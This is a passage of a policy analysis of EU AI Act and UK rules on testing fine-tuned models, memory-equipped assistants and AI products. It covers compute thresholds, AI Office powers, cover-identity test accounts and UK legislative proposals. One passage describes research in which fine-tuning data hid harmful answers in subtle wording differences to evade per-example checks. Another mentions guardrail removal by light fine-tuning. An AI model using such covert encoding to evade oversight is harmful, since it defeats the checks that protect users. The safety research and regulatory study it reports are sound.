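Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that the model processes in training. If the model trains on the same text ten times, each token counts ten times. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

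Suppose the base model in example B took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters for each token, and the insurer's fine-tuning processes 30 million tokens. That token count is high, since 500 claims of 1,000 tokens each would reach it only after 60 passes through the data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 5×10²⁵ ÷ 3 | 1.7×10²⁵ |
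| Threshold if the insurer cannot estimate the original compute | 10²⁵ ÷ 3 | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| The insurer's fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹¹ × 3×10⁷ | 1.8×10¹⁹ |

The first threshold is about 900,000 times the compute used in the insurer's fine-tuning, and the second is about 185,000 times. The insurer would need to train on about 28 trillion tokens to cross the first threshold.

The formula is an approximation. The Commission gives it for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some large models use only a share of their parameters, and for those the calculation above counts only the parameters in use. Training an adapter also skips some of the computation, because the base model's weights do not change. Neither point affects the result, since even if the model had ten times as many parameters and the insurer used a hundred times as much data, the fine-tuning would still fall about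 900 times short.

The size of the model matters little because it affects both sides of the comparison. If the formula also describes the original training, the model's size, P, cancels out, and the test becomes whether the customer trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging companies from modifying smaller models.

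Adding memory, instructions or tools to a model involves no training, so the budgeting firm in example C cannot become the provider of a general-purpose model under this test, however many notes it stores.

### Who answers for the insurer's version

The insurer is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model. It is exempt because the fine-tuning used little compute, not because only its own staff use the model. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights, and handling insurance claims could well qualify. It is unclear whether the original developer is responsible for the fine-tuned model or whether nobody is.

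There are several reasons to think the developer is the one modifying the model. The Commission says in a footnote to the guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. In example B, the developer stores the weights and the adapter, runs the training and serves the result. If that makes the developer the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of the lifecycle of the developer's own model.

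The Commission's explanation of the threshold also supports this answer. The Commission places systemic-risk duties on those who make large modifications because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these will affect the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general terms, and should take them into account. The insurer is also poorly placed to assess these effects itself. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a company that fine-tunes a model through an API may be less able to identify and reduce the resulting risks than one that has the weights.

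The case for the opposite answer starts with the wording of the lifecycle rule, which covers development by the provider or on the provider's behalf. Here the insurer chose the data and the purpose and ordered the training for itself. The guidelines state that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. On this reading, the one-third test establishes only that the insurer is not a provider. It does not make the developer the provider of the modified version, which might be a new model under recital 97 with no provider. Holtman and Chin (2025), cited by Sun and colleagues, raised this concern, noting that the guidelines leave it unclear whether certain modified models are unregulated.

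Making the developer responsible also raises a practical problem. The developer may have thousands of customers who fine-tune its model, and it may have promised them that its staff will not look at their data without good reason. It could assess the risk of offering fine-tuning as a service, but checking each customer's version would be much harder.

The case that the developer is responsible for a fine-tune is somewhat stronger when the developer hosts it, because the Commission singled out control of the weights. The case is much weaker if the insurer bought a fine-tune of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI would not control the modified version, and neither Microsoft nor the insurer would have used close to a third of the original model's training compute. The gap in responsibility is widest when a customer downloads an openly published model and fine-tunes it on its own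 computers.

If the developer is responsible, the AI Office could use an Article 92 decision to ask it for the base model with the insurer's adapter attached, provided the purpose of the evaluation justified this. If nobody is responsible, no provider would have to give the AI Office access to that adapter, and the Office could test only copies it built itself. Either way, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from the model's use, so it could not easily leave its own fine-tuning service out of the assessment.

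The insurer's version could still fall under the rules for AI systems, which have a separate test called "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that, under this test, a major change to a high-risk system creates a new system that needs a new assessment.

### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

The main objection to the one-third test is that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Sun and colleagues point out that light fine-tuning can change behaviour sharply, for instance by removing safety guardrails, while a much larger update may change little. The insurer's version might lose some of the base model's safeguards through fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold.

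*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator could assess the change in a modified model's behaviour. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

They set out two methods. The first is to test the original and modified models directly. Evaluators could compare how well each model performs across a range of abilities, known as its capability profile. They could also compare answers question by question, which could reveal changes that leave the overall scores the same. The second method takes fewer resources and relies on facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning technique, the compute and the amount of data. Researchers would first have to run experiments to find out how well these facts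 predict a change in behaviour. Compute could therefore remain a test, but only if it proved a good predictor.

The study does not set a threshold for how much change makes a new model, treating that as a legal and policy choice. It also leaves open how far to count parts of the wider system. In example A, if memory counted, a year of conversations might make the assistant behave differently enough to qualify as a new model, and someone would have to keep testing it as the memory changed.

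Holtman and Chin argue instead that the guidelines never clearly define a model, so neither compute nor behaviour can show whether someone has modified one. Sun and colleagues agree and recommend that the Commission add a definition to the guidelines. They do not claim that their own definition settles how large a modification has to be.

Chin and Holtman also propose that each provider state in advance, in its documentation, exactly what it considers its model to include. In example B, the insurer and the AI Office would then know whether the developer regards customers' adapters as part of its model. But the developer would have an incentive to leave them out, so the Commission would need some way to reject an unreasonably narrow description.

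Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly for assuming that companies can define the boundaries of a model or system when they deploy it and that its risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. They think these assumptions are often wrong for AI agents. If so, a better test for modified models would solve only part of the problem, because an agent's behaviour can change without anyone modifying the model.

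The Commission defends using compute on the grounds that many companies have to work out whether they are providers, so the conditions should be simple to check. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, which companies can estimate without running tests. A Commission spokesperson made a similar point about the threshold for general-purpose models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and says it will keep looking for alternatives. The European Commission (2025) reports that the Joint Research Centre's series of studies informed the guidelines, so the Commission had also heard from the experts who favoured looking at behaviour.

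A behavioural test would also have serious problems. A customer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, but it would learn how far the model's behaviour had changed only after training and testing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set reliable limits on the change in advance, and doubt that one will appear soon. Because of the variation between training runs that Choi and colleagues found, two insurers could use the same data and settings but get models that behave differently enough for only one insurer to become a provider.

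The compute test achieves predictability by excluding almost every modification that customers make today. The Commission could change that without a new law, because its own standard is already a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could keep the one-third figure for ordinary cases and rely on measured behaviour when a modification that used little compute removed an important safeguard. Companies would need fair warning, which would probably mean amending the guidelines.

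### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to test these models using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The lifecycle rule determines which versions of a model a provider must assess for systemic risk. The Commission expects providers to assess this risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, so testing a model once at release is not enough. All of the provider's own later versions are included. Whether a customer's hosted fine-tune is included depends on who modified the model, which is unresolved.

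According to Sun and colleagues, Measure 5.1 of the Code also lists safeguards outside the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, staged access through an API, and tools for companies that build on the model. A provider can thus meet a duty about its model partly by adding components to the surrounding system. If fine-tuning weakens the model's own refusals in a version like the insurer's, the developer's filters may still block harmful replies. A test of the weights alone would miss this protection, while a test through the developer's API might not show how the same adapted model would behave on another company's servers without those filters.

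After releasing a model, a provider may have to report incidents in products it does not control. The European Commission interprets a serious incident as any malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as death or serious damage to someone's health. An incident in a product like example C could qualify if the model's malfunction contributed to it. The provider would first have to learn of the incident, which may be difficult when another company runs the product.

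A provider that signs the Code can expect the Commission to focus on whether it keeps its commitments, and the Commission may reduce a fine in light of them. If a provider opts out of a chapter, it cannot use the Code to show compliance on that subject. Providers that do not follow the Code must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will typically need more detail from them, including about modifications made during a model's lifecycle.

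## The EU's powers over AI products in use

The AI Office's power to test general-purpose models probably covers only the models themselves. Other provisions determine who may inspect the finished AI systems that most people use. National market surveillance authorities, which check toys, machines and other goods against EU law, supervise most of these systems, and the AI Office supervises the rest. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the AI Office's powers over products and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

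### Which authority supervises which product

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the model inside it. The amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and extended the rule to cases where different companies in the same corporate group developed the system and the model. A developer therefore cannot switch to a national supervisor by moving its assistant into a subsidiary. According to recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators wanted coherence because the Commission already had sole authority over the models.

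The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions in which national authorities stay in charge even if one company made both the model and the product. These cover AI in products that have their own EU safety law (such as medical devices), AI that helps run critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

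The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the recitals, the starting point for this supervision is the risk assessments and audits under that law.

The AI Office has authority over providers, but it has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If an employer gives its staff an AI assistant from an outside developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer, even though the product is the same.

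The AI Office clearly supervises example A, the consumer assistant with a year of memory. A national authority supervises example C, the budgeting assistant, because the firm that sells it did not develop the model. Who supervises example B, the insurer's hosted fine-tune, depends on who counts as the system's provider. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can be a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. An insurer that built its claims tool around the fine-tune would fit that description, so a national authority would supervise it even though the developer hosts the model. If the developer had instead sold a finished claims product and tuned it for the insurer, the AI Office would supervise the developer.

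### What the AI Office may demand

The AI Office's powers over products are in Article 75a, which the amendment added to the Act (official text on EUR-Lex). The Office may act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens an investigation, but it may use many of its powers before then. The conditions for testing a model under Article 92 are stricter.

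The AI Office can send a company a simple request for documents and data or adopt a decision requiring them. The company may ignore a simple request, but it can face a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must answer a decision completely, and it can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office can also inspect a company remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal records. Some countries require a court's permission for this. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The Act's provisions on models do not grant this inspection power.

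Under *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies can be ordered to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This is the closest power to a product test, and it fits example A better than Article 92 does. Because the memory store is part of the system, the AI Office could ask for a test account that runs the developer's own software for choosing and summarising memories. It could also ask why the assistant kept one memory and dropped another.

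It is less clear how deep this access goes. The Commission's implementing regulation lists kinds of access for models, from an API to the weights, but there is no such list for products. Article 75d authorises the Commission to adopt detailed rules only on access to case files. "Access" might therefore mean an ordinary account, an account with the safety filters switched off, or the screens the developer's engineers use. Source code seems to be a special case. Under *Article 74*, an authority may see the source code of a high-risk system (one in a sensitive use, such as hiring) only if it needs the code to check the system and other tests have failed or been exhausted. According to recital 33, the AI Office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by relying on a related general one, so a general order for access would be a risky way to get the code.

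During an inspection, AI Office officials may examine any relevant data, which can include a real user's year of conversations in the developer's product. The wording does not restrict them to test accounts. Proportionality and data protection law limit this access, and also apply to the powers that the AI Office borrows from general product law.

Article 75a also allows the AI Office to order a company to retain data. This could matter a great deal in example A, because the assistant rewrites its summary of the user as she talks, and she can delete her chats. OpenAI's deletion schedule, for instance, has an exception for legal obligations, which would presumably cover a retention order. The order would have to come early, because it cannot recover older versions of the summary that the company never saved.

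The AI Office may appoint outside experts for this work and recover its full costs, including staff costs, from a company that broke the rules. That may help an office with few technical employees, although it can recover the costs only after doing the work.

A company that refuses to comply with a decision can face the same maximum fine as for models. The maximum for a prohibited practice is higher, at 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The listed reasons for these payments include refusing a binding information request or an inspection, but not refusing an order for access. To impose them for refusing access, the AI Office would probably have to argue that the refusal amounts to not submitting to an investigation. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings,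 and the company normally has at least 10 working days to respond.

If the AI Office finds a breach, its remedies for products are more precise than those for models. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, provides for corrective actions ranging from a change to the product to a recall. The AI Office could require the developer in example A to repair or switch off the memory feature without changing the model, so the insurer and the budgeting firm could continue to use the model. The regulation allows compulsory warnings only if a product is risky in certain conditions or for certain users. A fault that appears only after the product has accumulated months of memory would qualify.

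### A test account under a cover identity

Some of the AI Office's powers come from Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, which lets it acquire samples of a product, "including under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them (EUR-Lex, 2024). National authorities have the same power. It allows an inspector to buy a kettle in a shop without telling the manufacturer. There is a good case that it also allows an inspector to open an account with an AI assistant as an invented person and use it for months, but this is a matter of interpretation.

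The AI Act provides that references to a product in the regulation include AI systems, and that authorities may use the sampling power remotely. An online assistant has no physical copy to collect, so the nearest thing to a sample is an account. If accounts did not count as samples, the power would be almost useless for the products that the Act extended it to. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) tentatively reads "remotely" as meaning that the authority need not be in the same country as the company, but notes that the Act never explains the word.

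The regulation covers a product's use as intended and in ways the company could reasonably foresee, and an assistant with memory is meant for long use. This supports testing the assistant with a memory state that the inspector created, though a company might object that such a state is not a sample of its product. Laboratories also deliberately wear out tyres and washing machines before testing them, and giving an assistant a year of invented conversations is a similar kind of ageing.

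A second objection relies on recital 33. The AI Office must state its purpose when it requests information, and officials who use a secret account avoid doing so. However, Article 75a sets special conditions for information requests and inspections but none for buying samples, and the recital allows the AI Office to use general powers that the amendment did not change. The objection would be stronger if officials used the account to extract the product's hidden instructions or code, though they could reply that the regulation expressly permits reverse-engineering.

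A secret account would give the AI Office an instance built for testing, with memory created by the company's own software, and the company could not prepare for the test. The regulation calls for "adequate samples", so one account would not be enough to show that the product misbehaves in general. The AI Office would need many accounts with different histories, and accounts that talk all day to build up a year of memory quickly might trigger the developer's abuse checks. A secret account also shows only what an ordinary user sees, so the AI Office would still need an access order to find the cause of a problem.

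### Which rules the powers serve

The AI Office may use its powers to supervise the obligations that apply to AI systems, but most AI products have few specific duties under the Act, so the powers are more limited than the list of them suggests. At present the obligations are mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

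The prohibitions do give the AI Office a reason to test how assistants use memory. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The assistant in example A has stored that its user wants to leave her job and argues with her brother. If it used this information to influence her decisions, a test of the base model would probably not reveal this.

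The Digital Omnibus also banned systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general product if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 says these safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". This wording leaves open whether a provider must also guard against light fine-tuning by a customer, which few engineers would call a significant modification.

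The EU's powers over AI products cover risks to society at large less easily. If the AI Office suspected that a long memory made the assistant more likely to help someone attack a power grid, it could not investigate the assistant as a product on that ground alone, because the duty to control systemic risk and the power to investigate it apply to providers of models.

The AI Office might still combine the two sets of powers. Under Article 75a, it may use the information it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, including its chapter on models. Recital 32 is stricter about the Digital Services Act: information obtained under either law can be used under the other only if the company agrees. There is no similar barrier within the AI Act. If the AI Office tested the assistant for manipulation and found that memory weakened its refusals, it could therefore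 use the results in a case about the model. In example A, the same company would have to answer for both the assistant and the model.

The company's best defence would be that the product test was a pretext. EU courts can annul a decision that an institution adopted for a purpose other than the one it stated. The AI Office would need a genuine question about manipulation or transparency before it inspected the product, and separate grounds for any order under Article 92. Its safest course would be to adopt separate decisions for the product and the model, each with its own reasons.

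Authorities may also have a more direct way to test a live product. Recital 156 of the Act, which Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou reproduce, allows market surveillance authorities to act on any AI system that presents a risk, even if no specific requirements apply to it. The relevant procedure covers risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the amendment gave the AI Office the same powers for the products it supervises. An assistant that helped users plan violence would arguably qualify. Lawyers would probably dispute whether a procedure for dangerous products extends to a risk that only a few malicious users would create, but this procedure seems the best available basis for testing a live product for dangers that the model rules were meant to cover.

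### High-risk products that keep learning

The Act's rules on change over time apply to high-risk systems. None of the three examples is clearly high-risk as described, but small changes could make any of them high-risk. An employer might use the assistant to rank job applicants, the insurer might train a version to set life insurance premiums, or the budgeting firm might start to judge customers' creditworthiness.

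A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it or putting it to use, and again after a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's text defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

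It is unclear whether a growing memory state counts as learning. The Act's definition of an AI system includes the possibility of "adaptiveness after deployment", which describes an assistant with memory quite well. But the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and memory does not change those. Either way, the provider has good reason to plan for memory in its first assessment. If it did not, and memory later made the system break the rules, the change would meet the general definition of a substantial modification.

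A provider can describe in advance how the software chooses and summarises notes, but cannot know what users will tell the software. Since the exception covers changes in performance as well as in the system, the provider should arguably state how far the software's behaviour may change, for instance by testing it with a month, a year and three years of invented notes. An authority could then check those limits with test accounts, which is much easier than deciding whether each user's assistant has become a new system.

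Retraining raises a similar problem. If the insurer retrained its premium-setting version every month, each new training run would bring the variation that Choi and colleagues measured. They also checked the published documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found none that reported how often training failed. They propose that whoever trains a model should report how many runs missed a stated standard and the highest failure rate consistent with that result, and that regulators could set the standard. For example, if 59 runs all met the standard, the insurer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 would miss it, because at a failure rate of one in 20 the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A company could put such a figure in its plan for future changes, though 59 training runs would cost far more than one.

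Two other duties create evidence about adapted instances. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and give an authority access on a reasoned request. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, this includes, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Digital Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives companies flexibility but may make it harder for authorities to compare what different companies know about their products in use.

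A provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule does not fit a product with memory well, because the product may change as the customer keeps using it, without the provider altering it. An authority that wanted the memory as it was on the day of the incident would have to ask for a saved copy quickly.

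Older products may be exempt from these duties. According to recital 39, if one unit of a high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the duties start, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. A memory state that grows as the designers intended would probably not count as a design change. A hiring assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore accumulate years of notes on recruiters' preferences without needing the assessment.

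### National authorities and the insurer's tool

National authorities have the borrowed product powers but not the special ones in Article 75a, and some of their powers depend on whether a system is high-risk:

| Power | Who has it | High-risk systems only? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and test a sample under a cover identity | Both | No |
| Inspect a company on site or remotely | Both | No |
| Order access to a system, with explanations | AI Office | No |
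| Order a company to retain data | AI Office | No |
| See training, validation and testing data | Both | Yes |
| See source code | Both | Yes, if other tests are not enough |
| Get information on the underlying model through the AI Office within 30 days | National authorities | Yes |

Regulation 2019/1020 sets only the minimum powers, so a country could give its authority more, including the two that the table assigns to the AI Office. A country may also require its authority to go to court before using some of its powers. The reach of national authorities could therefore vary from country to country.

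In example B, the authority would deal with the insurer rather than the developer. The insurer would have to hand over relevant documents and data wherever they are stored, including on the developer's servers. If the developer does not allow downloads, the insurer could not hand over the adapted model, but it can use it. An inspector could therefore ask to see the claims tool working and send it invented claims, remotely if necessary. This would test the live instance without anyone reading a real customer's file. It reaches the insurer's version more directly than Article 92 does.

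The authority would have fewer legal reasons to run the test. A tool that drafts claims letters must avoid the prohibited practices and may have to meet some transparency rules, but the Act does not generally require it to be accurate or fair. If the insurer used its version to set life insurance premiums, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, and the authority could demand the past cases the insurer used to train it.

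The supervisor might then change too. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor handles high-risk systems that financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that a recital seems to cover any AI system such an institution uses, while the article itself suggests a narrower rule that would exclude, for example, building maintenance software. On either reading, the financial supervisor handles systems that set premiums. An insurance supervisor may know pricing models well but have little experience of testing language models.

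### The budgeting assistant and the 30-day route

In example C, the national authority can examine the parts of the product that the AI Office's powers over models don't cover. The budgeting firm is the product's provider, so the authority can demand the product's instructions, list of tools and memory store design. It can also enter the firm's offices. An inspector testing the product secretly would need an invented customer with a real bank account, because the assistant reads bank balances. The authority could open accounts for several invented customers, put some of them into debt and see what advice each customer gets after a few months. Examining the notes on actual customers would raise the same data protection questions as in example A.

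If the firm is based in another EU country, the authority there may have to enforce a demand for information. Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get the information can send a reasoned request to its counterpart in that country. The counterpart must then, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant.

The authority may still lack information about the model. Suppose the assistant began to recommend expensive loans to customers in debt, and the firm blamed a model update that it had neither requested nor tested. The firm could pass on the documentation that model providers must give to companies building on their models, but this may not cover the update.

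Article 75(3) of the AI Act lets an authority send a reasoned request to the AI Office if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself, which would presumably include asking the firm and perhaps the developer. The AI Office then enforces access to the information and, within 30 days, passes on whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

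Thirty days is a short time for the AI Office to get the information from a developer that resists. The authority also receives only the information that the AI Office considers relevant, and does not get access to the model. The AI Office might pass on the developer's own tests of the update, but those tests probably did not include the budgeting firm's instructions or its notes on customers.

The main limit of this route is that it covers only high-risk systems. A budgeting assistant that gives tips is probably not high-risk, but one that also assesses creditworthiness probably is. Even then, the authority may have to wait until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk begin to apply.

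A less certain route is already open under *Article 88*, which lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its job. Those powers include testing under Article 92, and the request need not concern a high-risk system. The authority in the loan case could ask the Commission to compare the model before and after the update, using the firm's instructions and invented notes that the authority had obtained or written itself. That would bring together the model and the product around it, which different companies control and different authorities supervise. But the Commission does not have to agree, and it would still need one of Article 92's grounds for testing.

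National authorities and the AI Office also share work on assistants like the one in example A. An authority that suspects such a product breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. Under the Act, if a general-purpose product appears to break the rules and a business could use it directly for a high-risk purpose, national authorities must evaluate it jointly with the AI Office. If an employer used the assistant to rank applicants, the national authority could look into the employer's use and the AI Office could look into the developer's product.

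## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement, and proposals for a statute

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's Article 92. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' consent and cannot require them to give it access. In late 2026 two parliamentary committees urged the government to change this by law. Two existing regulators, one for online services and one for personal data, already have legal powers over some products built on these models, though Parliament created those powers to address other problems.

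### What the Institute has been able to test

Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give the Institute their latest models ahead of release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. By January 2026 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, a minister told the House of Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

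The Institute's access can go well beyond a customer's. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the Institute unreleased safeguards and versions of its models trained not to refuse requests. This was for work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and completes tasks for its user. With such access, evaluators can measure what a model could do if its refusals failed, and test each safeguard separately.

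The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes its first published results, which came from tests of publicly available models in April 2024. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the models' ability to act on their own. The Institute's work on ChatGPT Agent came closer to testing a finished product, because the model had tools attached.

Institute researchers have also tested fine-tuning. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues looked for a way past checks that inspect training examples one at a time. They collected harmless replies from a model and used small differences in wording as a code for the answers to multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning on these replies through OpenAI's service, the model could answer harmful questions in the code, although every training example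 looked innocent. In example B, the insurer's hosted fine-tune, a developer that screens each claims letter separately could likewise miss a pattern across all of them.

Evaluators or developers had set up all of these instances for testing. The Institute does not appear to have published a test of a real customer's fine-tune or of an assistant with a real user's memory. It is free to open test accounts for example A, the assistant with memory, or example C, the budgeting assistant, but it would need the budgeting firm's consent to see the firm's instructions and tools.

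In September 2026 the Institute lost some of its access. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time the Institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the White House then asked both companies to withhold their next models from the Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

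The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it still tested "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", including GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

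### The frontier AI bill

The government first promised a law in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out its plans for Parliament. The speech, quoted in Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), said the government would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That wording points to models and their developers, not to the products that other companies build. The government was drafting a bill later that year, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The campaign group ControlAI says ministers also promised to give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis.

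No bill had appeared by September 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Ministers' language did become a little firmer. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if needed. In his October speech he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

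The October plans included amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also pointed out, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

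Burnham made the latest statement on 30 November, to a committee of senior MPs. He set out four guardrails, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants an international agreement on the guardrails during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with evaluation. He does not appear to have announced a bill to make testing compulsory.

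### What the proposals would let someone test

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is the oldest of the proposals. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced it in 2023 and again in 2025 as a private member's bill, without government backing, and it did not become law. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to admit auditors accredited by the Authority. Because this duty covered users of AI as well as developers, an auditor could have examined the insurer's tool and the budgeting firm's product, whereas a law on the most powerful models would not cover either company.

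In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a new oversight body that would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance and order dangerous products off the market. Separately, developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to the Institute for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

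Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the most advanced models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in UK safeguards, and the second is a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee wants a regulator separate from the Institute that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and suspend services (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

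Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable the human authorities responsible. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, lists relevant capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or acquiring money without human help.

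| Proposal | What it names | Who could test |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes's bill | AI that a business develops, deploys or uses | Accredited auditors |
| Human rights committee, on the Institute | New models from developers of powerful models | The Institute |
| Human rights committee, on the oversight body | AI systems, with prior approval for high-risk uses | The oversight body |
| Commons business committee | Models, their training and their deployment | Independent verifiers, at the regulator's demand |
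| Superintelligence bill | Systems, defined by capability | No testing body specified; it provides for monitoring of precursors |

Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has tabled three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for the Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Amending this bill would be quicker than waiting for a new one. However, it concerns the security of essential services, so it may be a poor place to settle how far the Institute's powers extend to consumer products.

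The human rights committee's plan would reach adapted instances better than the other plans for testing by a public body. Its report distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose models inside them, which it calls foundation models. The oversight body could therefore test the assistant in example A with its memory software running, and could test the budgeting assistant as a whole. The power over systems would also cover the insurer's version, but the Institute could demand that version only if a hosted fine-tune counted as a "new model". Parliament would need to write a rule on this to avoid the uncertainty that surrounds the EU's one-third threshold.

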